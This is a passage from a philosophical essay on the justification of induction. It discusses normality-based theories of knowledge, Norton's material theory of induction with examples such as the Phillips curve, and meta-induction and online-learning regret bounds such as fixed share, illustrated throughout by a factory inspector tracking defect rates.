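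The same method gives knowledge of the future. Suppose someone will flip a fair coin until it lands heads and then stop. The probability of heads within seven flips is 1 − 1/2⁷, or 99.2%, and within six flips it is 98.4%. An observer whose threshold for belief is 99% therefore believes at the start that heads will come by the seventh flip. After seeing tails on the first flip, she believes only that it will come by the eighth. She has dropped a belief after learning something compatible with everything she believed. Most theories of belief revision forbid this, but Goodman and Salow think a sensible observer would do it.

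A bag contains a fair coin and a double-headed one. Someone draws a coin at random, flips it 100 times and sees 100 heads. A fair coin could do this, but the probability that this coin is fair is now about one in 2¹⁰⁰. If the coin is in fact double-headed, she can know it. On this view, scientists come to know a law of nature in a similar way, by seeing a regularity so often that coincidence would be far less normal. By the same reasoning, enough bad parts would let an inspector know that a machine had changed.

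On this account, what a person knows depends on the question under discussion, and Goodman and Salow say that further work on how context supplies the question is "urgent". They also note that yes-or-no questions may make knowledge too easy, because relative to "Is it true that *p*?", someone knows *p* whenever *p* is true and probable enough. The person with the stopped clock would know that it was about noon, if that was probable enough on her evidence.

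### Normality as what needs no explaining

In *What Else Justification Could Be*, the philosopher Martin Smith calls an event abnormal if it would require special explanation. Evidence *normically supports* a claim if, among the worlds where the evidence holds, the most normal ones where the claim is false are less normal than the most normal ones where it is true. Smith proposes that a person is justified in believing a claim only if their evidence normically supports it.

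A claim can have normic support and still be less probable than a claim that lacks it. In *Justification, Normalcy and Evidential Probability*, Smith imagines that his laptop sets its background colour by randomly generating one of a million values, of which 999,999 give blue and one gives red. He turns it on and, before the screen lights up, sees that his friend Bruce's screen is blue. Given his evidence, his own screen is 99.9999% likely to be blue. Bruce's is somewhat less likely to be, since Smith might be hallucinating or the lighting might be odd. Yet he seems justified in believing outright that Bruce's screen is blue, but only in believing that his own very probably is. Raising the probability threshold for justified belief can't explain this difference, because the claim he may believe outright is the less probable of the two.

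Smith explains the difference by asking what would need explaining if each claim were false. If Bruce's screen were not blue, there would have to be some explanation of why it looked blue. If Smith's own screen were red, the generator would have picked the one red value, which would need no more explanation than any other pick. Likewise, he thinks a lottery ticket holder should believe that she will very probably lose, but not outright that she will lose.

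Normality in this sense also differs from frequency. In Smith's example, Tim would get home by six every day if roadworks did not keep delaying him. We can still say that he is normally home by six, even if the roadworks have made him late on most days. This suggests an answer to the earlier question about a machine that runs at a 10% defect rate for years after its tool wears out. As long as the worn tool explains the extra defects, 2% can remain the normal rate in Smith's sense, even though it has become rare and a customer would do better to expect 10%.

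For the inspector, Smith's account and the probabilistic one often agree, because a change in the machine would be improbable and would also need a cause, such as a worn tool. The two accounts disagree about pure chance. Smith holds that heads and tails are equally normal outcomes for a fair coin. Goodman and Salow object that, on this view, no run of heads could show that a coin was double-headed. According to them, Smith accepts a similar result about lotteries, denying that fifty wins in fifty years would justify believing that someone had rigged the draw. He attributes our suspicion of such a streak to a bias against patterned outcomes in the earlier of his two papers.

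On Smith's view, if defects occur purely by chance, ten bad parts in a hundred need no more explanation than two, so the inspector could never be justified in believing that the rate had risen. Smith could reply that defects, unlike coin flips, have causes worth looking for, but this would cover only processes that are not chancy. Goodman and Salow point out that errors in ordinary measurements come partly from many small chance events. Their view is more plausible here, since people do learn from runs of results that chance could have produced.

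Blome-Tillmann's *Statistical Evidence, Normalcy, and the Gatecrasher Paradox* offers a counterexample to the claim that Smith's idea of normic support explains why courts are reluctant to find against people on statistics alone.

### A small risk repeated a thousand times

Suppose the machine has a 0.1% chance of a break each day, whatever happened on earlier days. The probability of 1,000 days without a break is then 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. A break at some point in those 1,000 days is therefore more likely than not, even though it is very unlikely on any given day.

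If high probability is enough for justification, the inspector is justified in believing that any given day will pass without a break, but not that every day will. She must then refuse to draw a conclusion that follows deductively from her justified beliefs.

Smith's account allows her to draw that conclusion. If her evidence normically supports each of two claims, it supports both together as strongly as it supports the weaker one, and the same holds for a thousand claims. Smith's example is a dinner party that fifty guests have said they will attend, each with a 90% chance of turning up. If one failed to come, there would have to be an explanation, such as a cold or a car accident. The host's evidence therefore normically supports the claim that all fifty will come, although the probability of this is about one in 200. In a note, Smith considers the belief that nobody in an arbitrarily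 large group of apparently healthy people will soon have a fatal heart attack. He writes that justification for this belief "does not strike me as clearly disastrous".

An inspector who believed that no tool would break for a thousand days, and acted on it, would stock no spares, which could be disastrous for a factory. Smith does not insist that this belief is justified. He treats normic support as necessary for justification but leaves open whether it is sufficient, and he describes a "hybrid" view that also requires high probability. The hybrid view avoids the bad prediction but, like the high-probability view, it prevents the inspector from combining her beliefs.

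It is also unclear whether normic support covers all thousand days. If breaks occur at random, like lottery wins, it doesn't even cover tomorrow. If they come from wear, a failure tomorrow may need explaining, but so would a cutting tool that was still sharp after years of use. Her evidence would then support "not tomorrow" without supporting "not in a thousand days". The example assumes the same risk every day, which doesn't settle whether a break would need special explanation.

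In *What Justifies Belief?*, Backes (2019) describes a general dilemma for theories of justification. Theories based on high probability do not let people combine their justified beliefs, and he argues that theories based on normality demand too much of each belief. He concludes that different properties can justify beliefs in different epistemic environments.

Goodman and Salow consider two treatments and don't choose between them. The first compares situations along many separate dimensions. If each day is a dimension and all the days in fact turn out normally, the inspector can know in advance that there will be no break on any of them, although the probability of this was only 37%. On the second, the probabilistic account, what she knows depends on the question being asked. If the question is whether there will be a break on day 400, she can know that there won't be. If it is whether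 there will be a break in the next thousand days, she doesn't know the answer. She can know the answer for each day taken separately without there being any question relative to which she knows them all. This account fits the probabilities better, but it has the odd consequence that what she counts as knowing about day 400 can depend on what else is under discussion.

Goodman and Salow's 2021 model of radioactive decay fits a constant risk of this kind. It uses the question "How long from now until it happens?" and compares waiting times on a logarithmic scale, so both very short and very long waits count as abnormal. With a 99% threshold and an average wait of 1,000 days, the inspector would believe that the next break is between roughly 9 and 6,600 days away. If tomorrow passes without a break, the interval moves forward by a day. So every morning she believes that no break will happen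 in the next nine days or so, but she never believes that there will be no more breaks at all.

The choice of scale matters a lot. On an ordinary scale of days, the shortest waits have the highest probability density, so she could not rule out a break within the hour. Goodman and Salow defend the logarithmic scale as mathematically natural and cite research on how people perceive time. That research may explain why people feel safe from one day to the next, but it is weaker support for the claim that they are entitled to feel safe. On roughly the last nine mornings before the break, her belief is false, but it seems to her just as well founded as before.

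### Knowing which situation one is in

An inspector who learned all this would still not know whether her machine had just changed. Goodman and Salow's theory implies that she knows the machine is unchanged if her situation is normal, but to apply this she would first have to find out whether her situation is normal. This complaint resembles a familiar one about externalist theories of justification, which, as Backes notes, allow justification to depend on factors a person may be entirely unaware of.

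The complaint is fair, but Goodman and Salow set out to describe inductive knowledge, not to provide a test for change.

The probabilistic version offers some guidance on when to check. Suppose the inspector confirms that the tool is sound and then leaves the machine unwatched, with the same 0.1% risk each day. The probability that it is still unchanged is 99.0% after ten days and 98.9% after eleven. With a threshold of 99%, she can know for ten days that the machine is unchanged, provided it is, and then needs to look again. She would need to check sooner with a stricter threshold, and the theory does not specify which threshold to use.

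The figure of 0.1% most likely comes from records of how long earlier tools lasted. If a new supplier's steel wears tools out faster, those records will mislead her, as the tally did. To distinguish *N* from *B*, she needs evidence that would differ between them, such as the state of the cutting edge or enough new parts for a statistical test.

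## The view that each induction rests on local facts

The state of the cutting edge can warn the inspector of trouble. According to John Norton's *material theory of induction*, facts like this one also make the inference from the tally a good one. On his view, facts about the subject matter license an induction, and no general rule, such as the straight rule, can do so by itself. Where those facts don't hold, the induction is not licensed.

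### Bismuth, wax and radium

Norton (2003), in *A Material Theory of Induction*, compares two inferences of the same form. In the first, some samples of bismuth melt at 271°C, so all samples do. In the second, some samples of wax melt at 91°C, so all samples do. A few samples are enough for chemists to accept the first inference, but the second is weak. In the nineteenth century, John Stuart Mill thought that anyone who could explain such differences would have solved the problem of induction.

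Norton's explanation is that bismuth is a chemical element, and samples of an element generally have the same physical properties. This fact, which he calls the "material postulate", licenses the inference about bismuth. No corresponding fact licenses the inference about wax, because "wax" is a name for various mixtures of hydrocarbons, and two samples may differ in the composition that determines their melting point. The word "generally" is needed because some elements, such as sulfur, have several forms with different melting points.

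Norton's *The Material Theory of Induction* describes in detail a more striking case, Marie Curie's work on radium. She obtained a few tenths of a gram of radium from several tons of uranium ore residue, after several thousand crystallisations. Yet in her 1903 doctoral thesis she stated, as a general fact, that crystals of radium chloride look exactly like those of barium chloride. Ernest Rutherford repeated the claim in 1913, when very few people had seen such crystals.

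Curie was selective about what she generalised. She had prepared all her crystals herself, in Paris, but nobody would project those properties onto other samples. Even a crystal's exact shape would have been a poor choice, because common salt usually forms cubes but can form octahedra if urea is present. Both shapes belong to the same crystallographic system, one of seven that crystallographers define by a crystal's axes. It took crystallographers generations to work out that the system was the property to generalise. The fact that licenses the induction, which Norton names after the crystallographer René Just Haüy, is that each crystalline substance generally has a single characteristic crystallographic form. Curie still took a risk, because some substances crystallise in more than one system. But chemists also knew that analogous substances tend to form similar crystals, and radium behaves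 much like barium.

### Why not a better rule?

It is hard to write such facts into an improved rule. A popular proposal limits induction to "natural kinds", the categories into which nature divides things. But being a perfect cube is presumably as natural a category as any, and it does not generalise across samples of salt. If we define natural kinds as the categories that support induction, the rule amounts to using induction where it works. Mill's principle that the course of nature is uniform has a similar fault. Nature varies in most respects, so the principle can be true only of some, and we still have to find out which.

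Norton thinks probability theory doesn't remove the need for local facts either. Let *H* be the hypothesis that every sample of a salt belongs to one crystallographic system, and *E* the evidence that the first *n* samples do. *H* entails *E*, so *H* cannot be more probable than *E*. If we treat the samples as independent beforehand, each with probability *s* of belonging to the system, then

P(*H*) ≤ P(*E*) = *s*ⁿ.

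With *s* = 0.9 and *n* = 100, this puts the initial probability of *H* below 0.00003. If the bound has to hold for every *n*, the probability must be zero, and then no evidence can raise it. To learn anything about *H*, we have to assume from the start that samples tend to be alike. The mathematics doesn't determine which properties they share, since it would also let Curie project "is in Paris" if she gave that hypothesis a positive initial probability. A Bayesian, who represents degrees of belief or support as probabilities, can reply that sensible initial probabilities will reflect what chemists know about crystals. That is a reasonable way to do the calculation, but it largely concedes Norton's point, since the knowledge of crystals then comes from outside the probability calculus.

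Norton's general argument starts from the fact that an inductive conclusion goes beyond its premises. Any inductive rule therefore does badly in some possible worlds, and using the rule relies on the factual assumption that ours is not one of them. He also claims that no single fact could license every induction, but his argument for this is weaker because it is itself partly an induction from the failure of every past attempt to find such a fact.

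### When a licence runs out

An induction can go wrong in two ways, which Norton illustrates with snow. Suppose every past winter has been snowy. If the climate is stable, it is reasonable to infer that next winter will be snowy too, though the prediction may fail in an unusual year. If the climate is warming, the past winters no longer support the prediction, and making it is a mistake even if it snows. We could not tell from a single snowless winter which kind of error had occurred.

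Norton does not define normal circumstances, but his theory suggests a definition. An induction is reliable as far as its licensing fact holds, and circumstances are abnormal *for that induction* when the fact has failed. A worn tool removes the licence, but two bad parts in a row from a sound machine are only bad luck and leave it in place. Norton would therefore agree with the heroic reliabilists that something is wrong with the engineer's inference at part 1,001. He would not be judging the engineer, because by "inference" he means a relation of support between propositions, whatever anyone believes.

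This view makes normality relative to what someone is predicting. A worn tool may be abnormal for predicting defects but normal for predicting the parts' colour. The view also differs from Smith's on the machine that runs at 10% for years. If the factory has settled on running worn tools, and they wear no further, that new fact can justify a new induction from the later parts, and the engineer does not need to decide whether 2% is still the "real" normal rate.

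The definition is useful only if someone can state the licensing fact without mentioning the outcome. "Whatever keeps defects at 2% is still in place" would be as empty as Mill's principle. "The edge has worn by less than a tenth of a millimetre" is something the engineer can measure before the machine makes the next part.

Norton describes this as moving the risk from a rule to a fact. The risk remains but is easier to assess. Nobody can say how reliable "projecting observed frequencies" is in general, but evidence about tool wear is fairly easy to collect. In the extreme case, the licensing fact and the observations together entail the conclusion, so all the risk lies in accepting the fact.

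Sometimes the licensing fact also indicates where an induction will stop working. Galileo found that a falling body covers distances in the ratios 1, 3, 5, 7 in successive equal intervals of time. Many number series begin like this. But the ratios were the same whatever unit of time he chose. If we double the unit, for example, the distances become 1 + 3, 5 + 7 and 9 + 11, or 4, 12 and 20, which are again in the ratios 1, 3, 5. As Norton (2014), in *A Material Defense of Inductive Inference*, explains, this is possible only if the distance covered in interval *t* is proportional to

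*t*ᵖ − (*t* − 1)ᵖ

for some positive number *p*. The second distance is three times the first, so 2ᵖ − 1 = 3, which gives *p* = 2 and hence all the odd numbers. Given the fact about units, two measurements are enough.

That fact does not hold in a resisting medium such as air, where a falling body approaches a limiting speed. The time this takes gives the motion its own time scale, so the choice of unit matters. Galileo's series fits the first second or two of a skydiver's fall well. Someone who knew the series would extend it to the twentieth second unless they also knew the fact that justified it.

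### A relation that failed when governments used it

In a well-known case from economics, using an induction helped to destroy the fact that licensed it. In 1958 the economist A. W. Phillips reported that over nearly a century of British history, wages had tended to rise faster when unemployment was low. Prices in the United States followed a similar pattern between 1961 and 1969, when unemployment fell from 6.7% to 3.5% and inflation rose from about 1% to 5.5%. Some economists took the relation to mean that a government could choose to accept a little more inflation in return for lower unemployment. But in 1975 unemployment was 8.5% and inflation was about 9%, which did not fit the earlier pattern.

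Milton Friedman and Edmund Phelps had warned of this in the late 1960s. They argued that the relation depended on how much inflation people expected, because workers and firms take expected inflation into account when they set wages and prices. A simplified version, with invented numbers, is

inflation = expected inflation + 0.5 × (5 − unemployment),

with everything in percentage points. While people expect 2% inflation, the record will show 2% inflation when unemployment is 5%, and 3% inflation when it is 3%. A government that relies on this record may decide to hold unemployment at 3%, at the price of one extra point of inflation. In the first year it gets what it expected. But if people then come to expect whatever inflation was the year before, inflation will be 4% in the second year, 5% in the third and 12% in the tenth. The old relation was accurate as long as people expected 2%, and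 the policy gave them a reason to stop.

Robert Lucas's *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976) made this a general criticism, now known as the *Lucas critique*. The relations that economists estimate from past data partly reflect how people respond to the policies they expect. A new policy changes those expectations, and so may change the relations that economists used to predict its effects. Lucas accepted that the same models might forecast well in the short run. In Norton's terms, one record can license a forecast while policy stays the same without licensing a choice between policies.

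The episode supports the advice to investigate the licensing fact. Friedman and Phelps saw the problem while the relation still had a good record, because they asked why it held. More years of data from the 1960s would not have revealed the problem as clearly, since expectations had not yet changed much.

It is less clear how often the critique matters in practice. Neil Ericsson and John Irons (1995), in *The Lucas Critique in Practice*, searched the economic literature and found almost no evidence that it applied to estimated relations. Jesper Lindé (2001), in *Testing for the Lucas Critique*, used simulated economies to show that a standard test often misses the problem in samples of the size economists have. Glenn Rudebusch (2005), in *Assessing the Lucas Critique in Monetary Policy Models*, offered another reason why the relations appear stable. In plausible models, the changes that had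 occurred in American monetary policy would shift the estimated relations too little to detect.

Larger changes in expectations seem to matter more. In *The Slope of the Phillips Curve*, Jonathon Hazell and colleagues (2022) compared American states and found that unemployment has only a small effect on inflation. They attributed most of the sharp fall in inflation in the early 1980s to changed expectations about long-run monetary policy. So estimated relations can still be useful after some policy changes. The critique is most worrying when a policy is unlike anything in the data, which is also when the data provide the least evidence about how people will respond.

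### Where the licensing facts come from

Chemists learned by induction that samples of an element are alike. If every induction needs a licensing fact, theirs needed one too, and so did the induction that established that fact. Thomas Kelly pressed this objection by imagining someone just before they gain their first piece of inductive knowledge. They know only what they have observed and what follows deductively from it, and none of this seems general enough to serve as the licensing fact they need. John Worrall raised much the same objection.

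Norton's first answer was that the chain might end harmlessly, perhaps in brute facts of experience. He later accepted that this answer needed more work, and *The Large-Scale Structure of Inductive Inference* gives a fuller one. Investigators can adopt a licensing fact as a hypothesis, draw inferences from it provisionally, and then look for independent support for it. If they find none, they have to give up both the hypothesis and the inferences. In a mature science, the results support one another in many directions, with no fixed order from less to more general.

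Norton admits that such a network contains circles. For example, since Einstein connected mass with energy, evidence that mass is conserved has supported the conservation of energy, and vice versa. Norton considers a circle harmful only if it leads to a contradiction or leaves too much undetermined. Salmon's example of a harmful circle is a fortune-teller who consults a crystal ball to check whether crystal balls are reliable. Almost any method could pass such a test. Evidence could more easily count against Haüy's principle, because chemists could keep finding substances whose samples crystallise in different systems.

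This is a good answer for chemistry and physics, where much separate evidence bears on each licensing fact. It is less reassuring for an economy or a factory, where the engineer may have only one study of tool wear, from another plant. Checking one fact against others also helps less if a change affects several of them at once.

A critic could raise Hume's charge of circularity again about the network as a whole, since all its evidence is about the past. Norton thinks the charge works only against universal rules of induction, and his theory has none.

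### Does the theory depend on externalism?

In *Epistemic Benefits of the Material Theory of Induction*, De Grefte grants for the sake of argument that Norton's theory dissolves Hume's problem, but denies that this is a special advantage. He reads Hume as showing that nobody can give a good argument that induction is justified. This troubles internalists, but not reliabilists, who require only that induction be reliable.

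According to de Grefte, Norton is committed to an externalist view of the same kind. The facts that license inductions are facts about bismuth, crystals or machines. If chemists had been wrong about the elements, their inference about bismuth would not have been licensed, however carefully they reasoned. Norton wrote that such facts justify an induction "whether the inducing scientist is aware of them or not". He could also require that a person be aware of the fact, but the theory would still be externalist because the justification would still depend on whether the fact held.

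Norton replies that Hume's problem belongs to the logic of induction, which concerns what supports what, and that a theory of justified belief cannot solve it. He also says internalists can use his theory by being aware of the licensing facts. This does not seem to answer de Grefte's point about belief. The two engineers with identical tallies may both be convinced that their tools are sound when only one of them is right, and nothing in their minds determines which inference is licensed.

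Norton argues more convincingly that a reliable process may stop being reliable, and that someone who cannot identify what justifies their beliefs has no means of checking whether it has. Reliabilists can do some checking, since people can study their own methods, but a named licensing fact gives them something definite to study. De Grefte himself suggests that licensing facts may all share the feature of making inferences reliable, in which case the two views fit together well. Licensing facts might even help with Goldman's difficulty about how broadly to describe a process. For example, "predicting from the tally while the tool is sound" is a sensible description because the tool's soundness makes the predictions accurate.

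How much a person has to know for an induction to be justified remains disputed. According to *Does the Dome Defeat the Material Theory of Induction?*, a licence gives us a reason to believe that our sample is representative, though further evidence may override that reason. On this account, we are justified in generalising about bismuth's melting point because we *know* that bismuth is an element. Ruth Weintraub objects that if bismuth is an element but we believe it isn't, our samples do not justify the generalisation. Norton answers that the fault then lies in our beliefs and not in the logic. His answer keeps the theory consistent, but it means that a person needs more than the existence of a licence to work out what to believe.

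### Facts that nobody thought to check

Most people cannot state the facts that license their everyday inductions. De Grefte's example is the belief that water boils at 100°C. Many people hold it with good reason, but few could explain why it is safe to generalise from the water they have seen boil. One relevant fact is the air pressure, which is low enough at 3,000 metres above sea level for water to boil at about 90°C. A cook who has always lived by the sea could boil water for years without learning this, because the pressure there hardly varies and observations provide very little information about the effects of a condition that stayed the same throughout.

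Records from several places would help, and some methods of training machine-learning models likewise look for relations that hold across different environments. But somebody has to collect such records, and they show only the effects of conditions that differ between them. Before chemists could distinguish elements, compounds and mixtures, they had little idea which properties of a substance would be the same in every sample. Norton allows that scientists often have to presume a licence and confirm it later. Until they do, they are relying on something that may be false, or that may be true now but stop being true before they test it.

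The engineer knows to inspect the cutting tool because earlier tools have worn out. He may never have thought about the coolant, the humidity or the person who calibrates the gauge, and he cannot monitor everything that might matter. Under Norton's theory, he should investigate what his induction depends on, but if the supplier has always sent the same coolant, he may not learn that it matters until a different one ruins a batch. He still needs the tally, because a rise in defects may be the first sign that something he was not checking has changed.

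## Methods that assume nothing about the stability of the world

The engineer cannot check every fact his induction depends on, so he might prefer a defence of induction that needs none of them. Some philosophers have offered one. They argue that induction is the best policy available, so that someone who follows it will do about as well as anyone could have, however the world behaves. They do not claim that induction is reliable, even in normal circumstances.

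### Reichenbach's bet

Hans Reichenbach, writing in the 1930s and 1940s, accepted Hume's argument and tried to show that induction is still worth using. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he compared someone using induction to a physician who does not know whether an operation will save the patient, but does know that nothing else could. For Reichenbach, the aim of induction is to find the *limiting frequency* of an event, the value that the observed frequency settles towards as observations continue without end. If there is such a limit, the straight rule will find it, because the rule's estimate is the observed frequency. If there is no limit, he thought, no method could succeed, so the straight rule succeeds if any method can.

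A rule that is guaranteed to find the limiting frequency can still be wrong over any finite stretch, however long. Suppose a machine makes 2% defective parts for its first billion parts and 10% for ever after. The limiting frequency is 10%, but the straight rule's estimate will get close to that only after billions more parts. We could change the first billion results without altering the limit. For the same reason, many other rules share the guarantee. One of them predicts 50% for the first billion parts, whatever happens, and then adopts the observed frequency. Reichenbach preferred the straight rule partly because it is simpler to handle, but that is no reason to expect it to predict better in the meantime.

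He was also wrong that no method can succeed without a limiting frequency. A sequence that lacks one may still have plenty of structure, an objection that Sterkenburg's *The Meta-Inductive Justification of Induction* traces to a 1936 paper by Herz. Suppose a machine alternates between defect rates of 2% and 10%, with each regime twice as long as the one before. The overall frequency eventually swings between about 4.7% and 7.3% without settling, so the straight rule is always well off the current rate. An engineer who counts only the last 100 parts will be roughly right except just after each change, and those periods make up a shrinking share of the record.

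Reichenbach replied that if some rival method, even a clairvoyant's, predicted better, an inductive reasoner could notice its good record and start relying on it. He never worked this out, and the straight rule cannot easily be used both to predict events and to judge the methods that predict them.

Reichenbach compared induction to casting a net in unexplored waters, since not casting it guarantees catching nothing. Marc Lange's practical objection is that this assumes casting the net has no downside. The engineer could inspect every part instead of predicting, and whether he should depends on what inspections and wrong predictions cost.

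### Weighting methods by their record

Gerhard Schurz developed Reichenbach's reply into a theory of *meta-induction*, which is induction about which methods of prediction succeed. In *In Search for Optimal Methods*, Schurz (2023) describes it as a game. In each round, every method in a pool of *m* methods predicts the next event with a number between 0 and 1. A meta-inductivist sees these predictions and makes her own. Once the event occurs, each prediction incurs a loss between 0 and 1, such as its distance from the outcome. The pool can contain the straight rule, a count of the last 100 parts, an astrologer, or anything else whose predictions and record she can see.

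She could simply copy the method with the best record so far. This works very well if each method's losses are i.i.d., according to Ortner (2022), in *Adaptive Algorithms for Meta-Induction*. But a method may lead until she adopts it and then fail, and so may the next one she turns to. In the worst case, her success rate falls to zero while the methods she copies do tolerably well. She can avoid this by spreading her trust:

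1. After *n* rounds, she adds up the losses of each method *i* so far and calls the total *L*ᵢ.
2. She gives the method a weight of exp(−η*L*ᵢ), where η = √(8 ln(*m*)/(*n* + 1)).
3. She divides all the weights by their sum, so that they add up to one.
4. She predicts the weighted average of the methods' next predictions.

The number η is the *learning rate*. A higher η makes differences in past losses affect the weights more. With two methods and 100 rounds, a method that has made ten more errors than the other keeps about 9% of the weight.

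*Regret* is how far a method's record falls short of that of the best method it is compared with. Schurz's theorem, which he takes from work in machine learning, limits the meta-inductivist's regret per round after any number of rounds:

best success rate in the pool − her success rate ≤ 1.77 × √(ln(*m*)/*n*).

For 10 methods and 1,000 rounds, the bound is about 0.085, so if the best method scored 90%, she scored at least 81.5%. A pool of 100 methods raises the bound only to 0.12. If she knows in advance that there will be 1,000 rounds, she can set η accordingly, and the bound for 10 methods falls to 0.034, by a theorem that Ortner cites.

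The theorem places no condition on the events, which can follow a law, change without warning or be chosen by an opponent who wants the meta-inductivist to fail. It does require losses to lie between 0 and 1 and to be *convex*, which means that the loss from an average of several predictions is never greater than the average of their losses. The meta-inductivist must also be free to predict averages. In Sterkenburg's example of what happens when she isn't, one method always predicts 0, another always predicts 1, and she has to choose between them. An opponent can make her wrong every time, although one of the two methods must be right in at least half the rounds. Schurz's remedy is a group of meta-inductivists who divide their predictions in proportion to the weights, so that the group's average success comes close to the guaranteed rate.

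A special case shows how a guarantee can hold without any assumption about the world. Suppose each method gives probabilities, and its loss in a round is −ln of the probability it gave to what actually happened. Its total loss is then −ln(*P*ᵢ), where *P*ᵢ is the probability it gave to the whole record. A Bayesian who starts with equal weights on *m* methods gives the record the average probability, (*P*₁ + … + *P*ₘ)/*m*. A sum of positive numbers is at least as large as any one of them, so this average is at least *P*ᵢ/*m*. Her total loss is therefore at most

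−ln(*P*ᵢ/*m*) = *L*ᵢ + ln(*m*),

whichever method we compare her with. With ten methods she can never fall more than 2.3 behind the best of them in total, however many rounds they play. As Sterkenburg explains, she is using the exponential weights above with η = 1.

Schurz uses the theorem as the first step of a two-step answer to Hume. He argues that it is rational to follow meta-induction because mathematics alone shows that it is optimal. The second step draws on experience. Ordinary inductive methods have predicted much better than divination or astrology, so a meta-inductivist should currently favour them. This step relies on past success, but he thinks it avoids circularity because the first step has independently justified that reliance. Some writers extend the argument to deploying trained machine-learning models.

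The general bound is weak for rare events. At the sound machine, someone who predicts that every part will be good is wrong 2% of the time. A meta-inductivist with ten methods, including that one, could be wrong about 10% of the time over 1,000 parts and still be within the bound. Better guarantees exist for some ways of measuring loss. If the loss is the squared error, a related algorithm keeps the total regret below ln(*m*)/2 for *m* methods, or about 1.2 for ten methods, over any number of rounds. This guarantee is far more useful to an engineer comparing defect rates of a few per cent.

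### How a break can make the guarantee empty

Suppose method A is right in every one of 1,000 rounds and wrong in every one of the next 1,000, while method B does the reverse. Each scores 50% over the 2,000 rounds. For two methods and 2,000 rounds, Schurz's bound is 3.3 percentage points, so the meta-inductivist is guaranteed a score of only 46.7%. That guarantee would still hold if she were right in 934 of the first 1,000 rounds and wrong in all of the next 1,000.

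Her actual weights do almost exactly this. If the loss is the distance from the outcome, she loses less than one point over the first 1,000 rounds. When the break comes, A has no errors and B has 1,000. After 900 rounds of the second regime, A still has 100 fewer errors than B, and B has less than half a per cent of the weight. After 950 rounds, B has 6.5% of the weight. Their error counts become equal only at the end, and she scores about 1.3% in the second regime. Over the whole game she scores 50.6%, slightly better than either method.

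So she has no regret by the theorem's standard, even though she got nearly the whole second regime wrong. The trouble is that the standard compares her only with A alone and B alone, and both are poor methods over 2,000 rounds. Using A and then B would have done well. She was slow to switch for the same reason the straight rule was slow to adjust after the machine broke. She counts the whole record, so to catch up, B needs as many good rounds as A had in the first regime.

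Schurz insists that his theorem already covers changing environments, and it does hold in them. But Ortner warns that regret against the best fixed option can become "practically vacuous" when every fixed option does badly. In such environments, a method can satisfy the theorem's guarantee and still do badly.

### Letting the best method change

Herbster and Warmuth (1998), in *Tracking the Best Expert*, chose a harder standard. They divided the rounds into segments and compared their algorithms with the best *sequence* of methods, which may use a different method in each segment. One of these algorithms, *fixed share*, adds a step to the exponential weights. After each round, it first reduces the weights according to the losses, as before. Then every method gives up a small fraction α of its weight, which the others divide equally. If *v*ᵢ is a method's share of the total weight after the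 losses, its new weight is

*w*ᵢ = (1 − α)*v*ᵢ + α(1 − *v*ᵢ)/(*m* − 1).

If α is small, this keeps a method's weight from falling below α/(*m* − 1), however badly the method has done. The weight can then recover from that level, without the method having to make up for its entire past record.

Let A and B each give a probability of 90% to the outcome they favour, and measure losses as before by −ln of the probability. A method loses 0.11 when its outcome occurs and 2.30 when it doesn't. A Bayesian without the sharing step reaches equal weights only after 1,000 rounds of the second regime. With α = 0.0005, fixed share gives B about 80% of the weight after four rounds. Recovery is slower when each observation is less informative. If one method forecasts 2% defects and the other 10%, an average part provides little evidence about which is right, and the same shift would take roughly 50 to 100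 parts.

The total regret of fixed share, compared with any sequence of methods that switches *k* times in *n* rounds, is at most

ln(*m*) + *k* ln(*m* − 1) + *k* ln(1/α) + (*n* − 1 − *k*) ln(1/(1 − α)).

*A Closer Look at Adaptive Regret* (Adamskiy 2014) gives this bound in slightly different notation. It comes from the same arithmetic as the Bayesian's bound. We can treat every possible sequence of methods as one contestant. Its initial weight is the product of 1/*m* for its first method, α/(*m* − 1) for each switch, and 1 − α for each round in which it could have switched but did not. The bound is −ln of that weight. With ten methods, 2,000 rounds and three switches, there are about ten trillion sequences, but the algorithm needs to keep only ten weights.

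Each switch therefore costs ln(*m* − 1) + ln(1/α), and each quiet round costs about α. A smaller α makes quiet rounds cheaper and switches dearer. For two methods and 2,000 rounds, the bound on total regret comes to:

| Share α | No switch | 1 switch | 20 switches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 1.7 | 9.3 | 154 |
| 0.01 | 20.8 | 25.4 | 113 |
| 0.1 | 211 | 214 | 255 |

For scale, someone who always says 50% loses 1,386 over the same rounds. In the example with A and B, each method alone loses about 2,408, as does the Bayesian without sharing. The sequence "A, then B" loses 211, and fixed share with α = 0.0005 loses at most 220.

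The number α works like a hazard rate, although fixed share does not assume that breaks occur at that rate, or at random. A badly chosen α weakens the guarantee but never makes it false. Still, the table shows that choosing 0.0005 is a bet on long regimes. If we can choose α well only by knowing how often the world changes, the policy isn't as free of assumptions as it looked. Bousquet's *A Note on Parameter Tuning for On-Line Shifting Algorithms* partly addresses this with a way to tune α automatically. The extra loss is small, the same as that of estimating a coin's bias from its tosses, but the method needs more memory. Herbster and Warmuth also found a version for bounded losses whose regret depends on the losses of the best sequence and not on the number of rounds, so long quiet periods do not by themselves add to the regret.

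### Guarantees for each stretch of time

A bound on the total could still hide a bad regime among several good ones. *Adaptive regret* closes this gap by comparing an algorithm with the best method over any stretch of rounds, wherever the stretch begins. Adamskiy, Koolen and colleagues (2016) studied it for exactly this kind of forecasting. Fixed share does well by this measure, for a simple reason. When a new regime begins, every method has a weight of at least α/(*m* − 1), so over a stretch of *s* rounds the regret is at most

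ln((*m* − 1)/α) + (*s* − 1) ln(1/(1 − α)).

For the second regime in the example, this is about 8, while the Bayesian without sharing has a regret of nearly 2,200 over the same 1,000 rounds. Researchers had also tried other ways to get adaptive behaviour, such as restarting an algorithm at many times and combining the results. Adamskiy reports that two of these approaches are fixed share described differently.

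All this assumes that we can see how every method would have done, but often we see only the results of the option we chose. A factory that buys all its steel from one supplier does not learn that another supplier's steel has improved. To notice such changes, we have to try the neglected options now and then, which loses some reward even when nothing has changed. According to Ortner, an algorithm from 2002 has a regret of order √(*SKT* log(*KT*)) in this setting, where *K* is the number of options, *T* the number of rounds and *S* the number of changes, but the user has to supply *S*. In 2019 Auer and colleagues published an algorithm that tests for changes and achieves nearly the same order without being given *S*, when each option's rewards come from a fixed distribution between changes.

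In all these results, the regret per round is guaranteed to approach zero only if the number of breaks grows more slowly than the number of rounds. If a machine changes every twenty parts indefinitely, the losses from switching never average out, and the guarantee allows a permanent shortfall. These methods assume nothing about stability, but their guarantees are much more useful when there is some.

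### The best of a bad lot

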